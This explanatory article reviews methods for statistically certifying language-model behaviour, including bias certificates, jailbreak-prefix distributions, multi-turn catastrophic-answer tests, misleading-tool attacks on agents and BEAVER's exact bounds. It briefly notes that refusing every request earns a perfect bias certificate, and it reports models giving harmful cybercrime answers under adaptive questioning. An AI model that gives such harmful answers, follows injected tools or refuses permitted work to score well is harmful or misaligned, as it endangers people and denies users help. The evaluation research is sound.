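The random-token prefixes show how far average behaviour can be from the worst case. Each is 100 tokens long, so a 32,000-token vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁵⁰ of them. Chaudhary and colleagues point out that this distribution gives a non-zero probability to every jailbreak of that length, including undiscovered ones. This has little practical value, because even if 10¹⁰⁰ of those prefixes were working jailbreaks, a random draw would essentially never produce one. The model could still receive certified bounds of [0.93, 1].

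Real users also don't draw their prompts from the research group's generators. The paper advises developers to build distributions from prompts in their own field, which would bring the certificate closer to actual use. Naming a demographic group outright may also cause problems. *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs* reports that such prompts distort measurements, consistently making models appear to rate text associated with White people as negative too often. LLMCert-B's prompts also name the demographic group, so its results may not carry over to conversations in which a model infers someone's race or gender from a name or dialect.

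The largest gap is between bias and what the detector flags as bias. For BOLD, the detector uses a classifier to score how favourably a text portrays someone. It flags a pair of answers if their scores differ by more than a threshold, or if either answer crosses the threshold alone. The group had three people judge each of 490 pairs of answers and took the majority view. The detector agreed with that view in 76 percent of cases. The judges agreed with 93 percent of its flags, but it caught only half of the pairs they considered biased. These figures imply that the judges considered about 45 percent of the pairs biased, while the detector flagged about 24 percent.

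Suppose, hypothetically, that a model's answers are biased for 20 percent of prompt sets. If the detector flags half of these and 3 percent of the unbiased sets, it flags 12.4 percent of all sets (10 percent plus 2.4 percent). It therefore passes 87.6 percent, although only 80 percent are unbiased. If 44 of 50 sampled sets pass, the interval is about [0.76, 0.95], which happens to include the true figure of 0.80. With 10,000 samples, it would shrink to roughly [0.87, 0.88] and exclude the true figure. More sampling makes the estimate of the detector's pass rate more precise but doesn't reduce the detector's error.

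Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are probably too favourable for this reason. They also suggest that combining many observations often evens out the detector's mistakes. That works only when the mistakes cancel out, and this detector mostly errs by missing bias. In *Lumos*, the group accepts that results depend on the judge's accuracy and treats better judges as a separate research problem. Separating the two problems is sensible for research, but anyone who relies on a certificate needs both a sound certification method and an accurate judge.

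The cruder DecodingTrust detector looks for phrases such as "I agree". It flags bias only if the model agrees with a stereotype about some groups but not others, so a model that agrees with the stereotype about every group passes.

A model can also get a good certificate by refusing to answer, and a chatbot that refused every request would get a perfect one. Refusals accounted for some of the good results of GPT-4 (on DecodingTrust), Claude and the Llama models. The paper accepts refusal as a valid defence against hostile prompts but says that a neutral, helpful answer may be better. A developer would need to certify helpfulness separately to tell a fair model from one that only refuses to answer.

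### Is this more than ordinary sampling?

LLMCert-B draws a random sample, counts the passes and applies a formula that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. A sceptic could say that this is an opinion poll, and that "certification" is too grand a name for a test score with error bars because it suggests the kind of guarantee given by verifiers that prove things about every input.

The group presents the specification as the new part of its method. A benchmark is a fixed list of questions, and unless they were drawn at random from a defined population, no formula can extend the score to other questions. LLMCert-B starts with a short program that defines a population of prompts too large to list and can sample from it at random. The group describes the result as the first relational specification for trustworthy language models. *Lumos* introduces a language for writing such programs and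 describes earlier specifications, including the group's own, as ad hoc and hard to generalise. It also argues that general-purpose scripts leave developers to ensure by hand that the samples are independent. Dependent samples would invalidate the interval.

The GPT-4 result supports the group's answer. One fixed jailbreak gave 99.9 percent, and the weakness appeared only when the test used a distribution of altered jailbreaks. The confidence interval contributed little, since a plain average over the same draws would also have revealed the weakness. The statistics are ordinary, as the sceptic says, but the group is right that choosing and defining the population is hard. Most of a certificate's value therefore depends on whether its distribution is worth knowing about, which the confidence level cannot measure.

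### Guarantees that hold for the worst input

Random sampling can support a worst-case guarantee if a theorem connects the average to each individual input. Randomized smoothing, the noisy-copies technique that the group set aside for language models, is the best-known example. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove such a theorem for images. If the most common class among the noisy copies has a probability of at least p under noise of standard deviation σ, with p above one half, no change to the image smaller than

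R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, and R measures the total change across all pixels. A small change to the image only shifts the cloud of noisy copies slightly, so most of the new cloud overlaps the old one and the winning class keeps its majority.

The same 50 clean draws that give LLMCert-B a lower bound of 0.929 would give randomized smoothing a radius of about 0.73, with σ at 0.5. Turning one pixel from black to white is a change of 1 on this scale. Both methods use ordinary sampling, but randomized smoothing has a theorem that turns the result into a guarantee against any attacker who stays within the radius. LLMCert-B has no such theorem, because a model's average behaviour over many prefixes puts no useful limit on how it responds to a particular one.

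Smoothing can also reduce accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, one smoothed classifier classified 67 percent of images correctly and was provably correct within a radius of 0.5 for 49 percent.

One version for text, *CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), replaces random words with synonyms and takes a majority vote over the model's answers. It also uses Clopper-Pearson intervals, and it certifies that the winning label stays the same under any replacement of up to a certain number of words. This suits tasks with a fixed set of labels, such as deciding whether a review is positive, but it would not cover a paragraph-long prefix in front of an open-ended question.

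Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, obtain a bound that holds for every possible prompt. Their goal is to keep a chatbot on its topic. They pair the main model with a small guide model G, trained only on text about that topic. The main model proposes a response y, and the system releases it only if the main model's probability for y is at most 2^(kN) times the guide's, where N is the length of y in tokens and k sets the strictness. After T rejected proposals, the system declines to answer. Each attempt can therefore release y with a probability of at most 2^(kN)·G(y), which gives

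Pr[system outputs y | any prompt] ≤ T · 2^(kN) · G(y)

The guide does not take the prompt as input, so an attacker cannot influence the right-hand side. These bounds can also be far smaller than sampling could support. For a service that handles ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-topic response a year, Emde and colleagues suggest a bound of about 10⁻⁹. Establishing a rate that low by sampling would take about 3.7 billion draws without a failure.

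However, each bound applies to only one response. There are too many off-topic responses to add up their bounds, so Emde and colleagues check a finite dataset of them instead. Like smoothing, the method certifies a modified system, not the original model. The method would be hard to adapt to bias, because a biased sentence about an engineer is still about engineering, and the guide model might assign it a high probability.

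## How are comprehension, conversational risk and other behaviours certified?

LLMCert-B samples random prompts, checks the responses automatically and computes a Clopper-Pearson interval. This procedure works for any behaviour a program can check, and Singh's group has also applied it to reading comprehension, dangerous conversations, driving scenes and software agents. Each application needs its own prompt distribution and checker.

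### Reading comprehension

LLMCert-C bounds the probability that a model correctly answers questions about text in its prompt. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026) was published at the AISTATS conference, but the figures below come from the April 2025 preprint.

The questions come from a knowledge graph, a database whose nodes are things, such as drugs and diseases, and whose edges are relations, such as "treats". One type of medical question asks which drug treats disease B but is unsafe for patients with disease A. To create a question of this type, the program picks a random drug and two diseases that have these relations to it. It then fills in a random question template, using a random synonym for each item's name.

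Next, the program adds source texts that contain the facts needed for the answer. It can shuffle them and add distracting texts about related drugs or diseases. Finally, it lists several answer options, and the model passes if it gives the number of the correct one.

Chaudhary and colleagues wrote nine medical specifications using PrimeKG, a knowledge graph for precision medicine, and 50 more using Wikidata5m, which covers general knowledge from Wikipedia. Each Wikidata5m specification covers questions that start from one entity and follow a chain of up to four relations, and it allows about 3 × 10¹⁵ different questions on average. Every certificate used 250 random prompts and a confidence level of 95 percent.

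The table shows average certified bounds for prompts with shuffling and distracting texts ("noisy") and without them ("clean"). The "fixed test" columns give accuracy on an ordinary benchmark of 50 questions per specification.

| Model | Wikidata5m fixed test | Wikidata5m clean | Wikidata5m noisy | PrimeKG fixed test | PrimeKG clean | PrimeKG noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.87 | 0.80–0.89 | 0.64–0.75 | 1.00 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.92–0.98 |
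| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.80–0.89 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.81 | 0.72–0.83 | 0.43–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.89–0.96 |
| Phi-3 (14B) | 0.63 | 0.54–0.66 | 0.33–0.45 | 0.98 | 0.93–0.98 | 0.75–0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 0.61 | 0.50–0.63 | 0.33–0.45 | 0.97 | 0.91–0.97 | 0.84–0.92 |
| Phi-3 (3B) | 0.58 | 0.50–0.61 | 0.32–0.45 | 0.92 | 0.85–0.92 | 0.70–0.81 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 0.51 | 0.43–0.55 | 0.27–0.39 | 0.87 | 0.80–0.89 | 0.70–0.80 |
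| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.38 | 0.30–0.41 | 0.22–0.33 | 0.48 | 0.43–0.56 | 0.39–0.52 |

Noise lowered every model's bounds. GPT-4o's fell from 0.80–0.89 to 0.62–0.74 on Wikidata5m, and Gemini 1.5 Flash's fell even further.

Chaudhary and colleagues also argue that ordinary benchmarks inflate scores, because the fixed-test scores approach or exceed the certified upper bounds. But the fixed test used clean prompts, so its scores should be compared with the clean certificates. Every fixed-test score in the table lies within the matching clean interval, such as GPT-4o's 0.88 within 0.80–0.89. On Wikidata5m, all eight scores are slightly inflated, at 2 to 5 points above the middle of the interval, perhaps because the fixed test used only one name for each entity. Most of the gap between GPT-4o's 0.88 and the interval of 0.62–0.74 comes from harder prompts, and a fixed test with distracting texts would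 have shown it too.

The multiple-choice format makes checking reliable, but it also makes the task easier. With five options, as in the prompts' worked examples, guessing would score 20 percent. The smallest Llama model did little better than that on noisy Wikidata5m questions. In the preprint, one of the worked medical examples has the right drug but the wrong option number, and the checker reads only the number. If the actual prompts contained the same error, it may have lowered some models' scores by a few points.

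In the main tests, the group also had models answer first and then give a short reason. When it let Phi-3 (3B) work step by step, the model's average bounds on clean prompts rose by 0.11. The certificates may therefore understate what models can do when they reason before answering, as many now do.

### What an average of 50 certificates means

Each Wikidata5m interval in the table averages the bounds of 50 separate certificates. Each certificate has at least a 95 percent chance of containing the true rate for its own specification, but the chance that all 50 do so can be much lower. If each chance were exactly 95 percent and the errors were independent, it would be 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8 percent. Computing each certificate at 99.9 percent confidence would guarantee at least 95 percent confidence in all 50 at once.

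The average rate is much easier to pin down, because an overestimate for one specification tends to cancel an underestimate for another. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent outcomes, makes this precise. For 50 × 250 = 12,500 answers, the observed average is within

√(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 12,500)) ≈ 0.012

of the true average with 95 percent confidence. The intervals in the table extend about 0.06 to either side, so they are about five times wider than they need to be. Averaging the bounds has no 95 percent guarantee in general, but here it is very conservative.

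Overlapping intervals are therefore weak evidence that two models are equally good. On noisy Wikidata5m questions, the intervals for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Phi-3 (14B) overlap slightly, but their midpoints are about 0.10 apart, far more than chance would explain. The midpoints for Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o are only about 0.015 apart, too close to rank the two models.

On noisy medical questions, GPT-4o's bounds of 0.85–0.95 overlap with the 11-billion-parameter Llama's bounds of 0.84–0.92, and the 2,250 answers behind each interval are too few to separate the two models. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore overstate their results when they write that the larger models' lower bounds exceed the smaller models' upper bounds.

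Even a clear ranking applies only to the average over these specifications. A model with a higher average could still be worse at questions about drug interactions, so a hospital should look at the certificate for that specification. The models may also have received different prompts, since the program trims the source texts to fit each model's input limit.

### Dangerous conversations

C3LLM, which the group presented at ICLR in 2026, bounds the probability that a model gives a catastrophic answer during a conversation. Wang and colleagues tested 28 scenarios about chemical and biological harm and 40 about cybercrime. For each scenario, they built a graph of 100 questions that links questions with similar meanings. A program draws a sequence of questions from the graph and asks the model those questions in one conversation. GPT-4o then judges whether any answer is catastrophic.

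For every scenario, the team drew 50 conversations from each of four distributions. "Random" picks questions regardless of the edges and sometimes adds a jailbreak. "Path" follows the edges, and "constrained path" also limits which questions can come last. "Adaptive" accounts for whether the model refused the previous question.

The table gives the cybercrime results. Each entry shows the median lower and upper bounds over the 40 scenarios, rounded to two decimals, and higher numbers are worse.

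| Model | Random | Path | Constrained path | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0.00–0.07 | 0.00–0.11 | 0.00–0.11 | 0.00–0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.03–0.21 | 0.12–0.37 | 0.20–0.47 | 0.20–0.47 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.09–0.31 | 0.23–0.51 | 0.31–0.60 | 0.32–0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 0.37–0.66 | 0.26–0.55 | 0.43–0.72 | 0.39–0.68 |
| Mistral Large | 0.65–0.89 | 0.40–0.69 | 0.53–0.81 | 0.57–0.83 |
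| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.72–0.94 | 0.47–0.75 | 0.54–0.81 | 0.54–0.81 |

The paper's headline figure of 70 percent for the worst model comes from DeepSeek-R1's median lower bound of 0.72. About half of the cybercrime scenarios had lower bounds at least that high.

Chemical and biological scenarios produced lower rates for every model except Nova Premier, whose rates were low in both groups. Claude Sonnet 4's interval was 0.00–0.11 under all four distributions. DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large tied for the worst result, at 0.55–0.82 under the random distribution.

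Wang and colleagues rank Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Premier as the safest. Three of the paper's six authors work at Amazon, and an Amazon research gift supported the work. This conflict of interest makes an independent repeat more valuable, though it does not make the ranking wrong. Wang and colleagues attribute Nova's low rates largely to built-in guardrails that often block unsafe content. Nova's certificate therefore describes the model together with its filters, whereas the group switched off Gemini's filters when it certified bias.

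The choice of question writers may also have affected the ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large wrote the questions, and DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Large also had the worst results. Models willing to write such questions may be more willing to answer them, but a model may also respond differently to its own phrasing. Repeating the test with questions from other models would help distinguish these explanations.

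Wang and colleagues compared their bounds with the share of harmful answers when each question was asked separately. For DeepSeek-R1 on cybercrime, the certified lower bound was more than 5 points higher than that share in 157 of 160 cases (40 scenarios under four distributions). Some of this gap arises because a conversation gives the model several chances to answer harmfully. If a model answered 20 percent of separate questions harmfully, it would give at least one harmful answer to five independent questions 67 percent of the time. When the comparison was an ordinary test with fixed five-question conversations, the lower bound was more than 5 points higher in only 22 of the 160 cases.

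### Probabilities, counts and adaptive tests

Wang and colleagues explain the benefit of certification by converting a probability into a count. If the interval is 0.4–0.6, they write, at least 40 percent of possible conversations can lead to a catastrophic answer. With five questions from a pool of 100, that could mean 4 billion conversations.

This is valid only if every conversation is equally likely. Suppose there are ten possible conversations, and the program draws one of them half the time. If only that one is harmful, the probability of harm is 50 percent, even though just one conversation in ten is harmful. C3LLM's path distributions are also uneven. The program chooses each available neighbour of a question with probability one half when there are two, but one twentieth when there are 20, so paths through sparsely connected questions are more likely. The model's answers can also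 vary between runs, so a conversation may have a probability of harm instead of being simply harmful or harmless.

An adaptive distribution makes comparisons between models harder to interpret, because two models that refuse different questions will then face different conversations. Each model's interval is still valid, since its 50 conversations are independent draws from the same process. The intervals estimate how often one questioning strategy succeeds against each model, which is useful for judging the risk from someone who uses that strategy, but they do not show which model would answer the same list of questions more safely.

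### Lumos: specifications as programs

The group's specification language, *Lumos*, came out in December 2025. It represents possible scenarios as a graph with text attached to its nodes and edges, and a program turns random parts of the graph into prompts.

A program for C3LLM's path distribution starts with the command estimateProb, which sets the confidence level, the number of samples and the statistical method. The program then picks a random question from the graph, a random neighbour of that question, and an unused neighbour of the second question. It sends the questions to the model in turn, adding the conversation so far to each prompt. It ends with toEstimate and a condition, here that an external judge rates all three answers as safe. Lumos runs everything between the two commands from the same starting state for each sample, so the samples are independent and follow the same distribution.

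An adaptive conversation needs only a few changes to this program. The same language can express comprehension questions sampled from a knowledge graph and the bias specifications, which compare several answers. But Lumos relies on outside code to set sampling weights, edit images and judge answers. If that code carried information over from one run to the next, the samples would no longer be independent.

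The group also used Lumos to write what it describes as the first safety specifications for vision-language models in driving scenes. These models answer questions about images. In scenes with a right turn in the rain, Qwen-VL gave incorrect or unsafe answers with a probability of at least 90 percent. Another model, Llava, sometimes advised driving ahead despite a barrier dangerously close to the car. The 90 percent figure measures a general-purpose model's answers, not the crash rate of a real car, but it is still strong evidence against using Qwen-VL for driving without further training.

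### How agents choose tools

An AI agent often has to pick an outside tool, such as a calendar or a database, from a registry that anyone can add to. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025), in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection*, certify how often an agent still picks a suitable tool after other publishers add misleading ones. In each trial, search software shortlists ten tools from a pool of about 300, and a language model picks one. This happens ten times, with new misleading tools each time.

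For the two most damaging kinds of addition, 1,000 trials gave an upper bound of about 20 percent on the success rate. The upper bound stayed below 50 percent even when the researchers forced the shortlist to include a suitable tool, so both the language model and the search software contributed to the failures. *CAGE* (2026), a paper on authorising agents' actions, describes the first version of the method, ToolCert, as giving lower bounds on accuracy. An upper bound is better for exposing a weakness, but it cannot show that an agent is safe.

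The 20 percent figure depends on a strict definition of success, in which one bad choice in ten rounds fails the whole trial. An agent that chose well 85 percent of the time, independently in each round, would pass about 20 percent of trials. That standard makes sense if a single wrong choice could expose private data, but less so if the agent can try again.

The misleading tools also adapt to the agent's previous choice. Yeon and colleagues acknowledge that without this adaptation, the bound would be close to the agent's ordinary performance. The distribution better represents a persistent, responsive adversary than the normal growth of a registry, though they call it realistic. The main tests used small open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

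### BEAVER: bounds without sampling

For short answers, the group can do without random sampling. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) bounds the probability that a model's response to one particular prompt is acceptable, as judged by a fixed program such as a toxicity classifier. These bounds are certain, so they need no confidence level.

BEAVER builds a tree of possible responses. Each time it runs the model on an unfinished response, it gets the probability of every possible next token. It multiplies the probabilities along a branch to get the probability of that response. Suppose the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 0.55 and the unacceptable ones 0.15. The unfinished branches have the remaining 0.30, so the probability of an acceptable response is between 0.55 and 0.85. If a developer requires at least 0.9, BEAVER can already certify the prompt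 as risky.

BEAVER always extends the most probable unfinished branch. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no method extending one branch per run of the model can resolve all branches above a chosen probability in fewer runs. Adding a token can never make a response more probable, so every method has to extend all the unfinished branches above that probability, and BEAVER extends no others.

BEAVER tested five open-weight models for leaking private email addresses, writing insecure code and producing toxic text, with 300 prompts for each task. For Gemma-3-12B, it certified 281 of the toxicity prompts as risky and one as safe, leaving 18 undecided. A sampling-based method certified only 52 as risky. Across all five models, BEAVER certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as the sampling method for toxicity, but only 1.2 times as many for insecure code.

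BEAVER was compared with a method that adds up the exact probabilities of the distinct responses it samples, not with the group's usual Clopper-Pearson certificate. That method is slow when there are many possible responses. If a prompt fails often, Clopper-Pearson can need fewer model runs than either method. For example, if 3 of 10 sampled responses are acceptable, the interval is about 0.07–0.65, entirely below 0.9, and ten responses of 32 tokens take at most 320 runs. BEAVER averaged about 595 runs per toxicity prompt for Gemma. Its main advantage is certainty, which matters most when even a small chance of error is unacceptable.

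Wadhwa and colleagues also combined BEAVER with sampling. They counted a prompt as risky if the model had a more than 10 percent chance of revealing an address from a known leaked set. They drew 300 prompts at random from a distribution of hostile prompts, counted how many BEAVER certified as risky, and computed a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of such prompts in the whole distribution. For each of the five models, at least 42 percent of the prompts in the privacy distribution were risky, with 95 percent confidence.

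In another experiment, they checked whether two reasoning models' answers match the reasoning the models write first. They sampled chains of reasoning and ran BEAVER on the answers that could follow each one. Even when the code drafted in the reasoning passed the security check, BEAVER certified the final answer as risky in 22 percent of cases for one model and 49 percent for the other.

BEAVER needs the model's next-token probabilities, so outsiders cannot use it on most closed models, although the developers can. The tests covered responses of at most 32 tokens, about a sentence or two, and BEAVER still left 161 of 300 insecure-code prompts undecided for Qwen2.5-14B. The number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, so full chatbot replies are still far too long for it.
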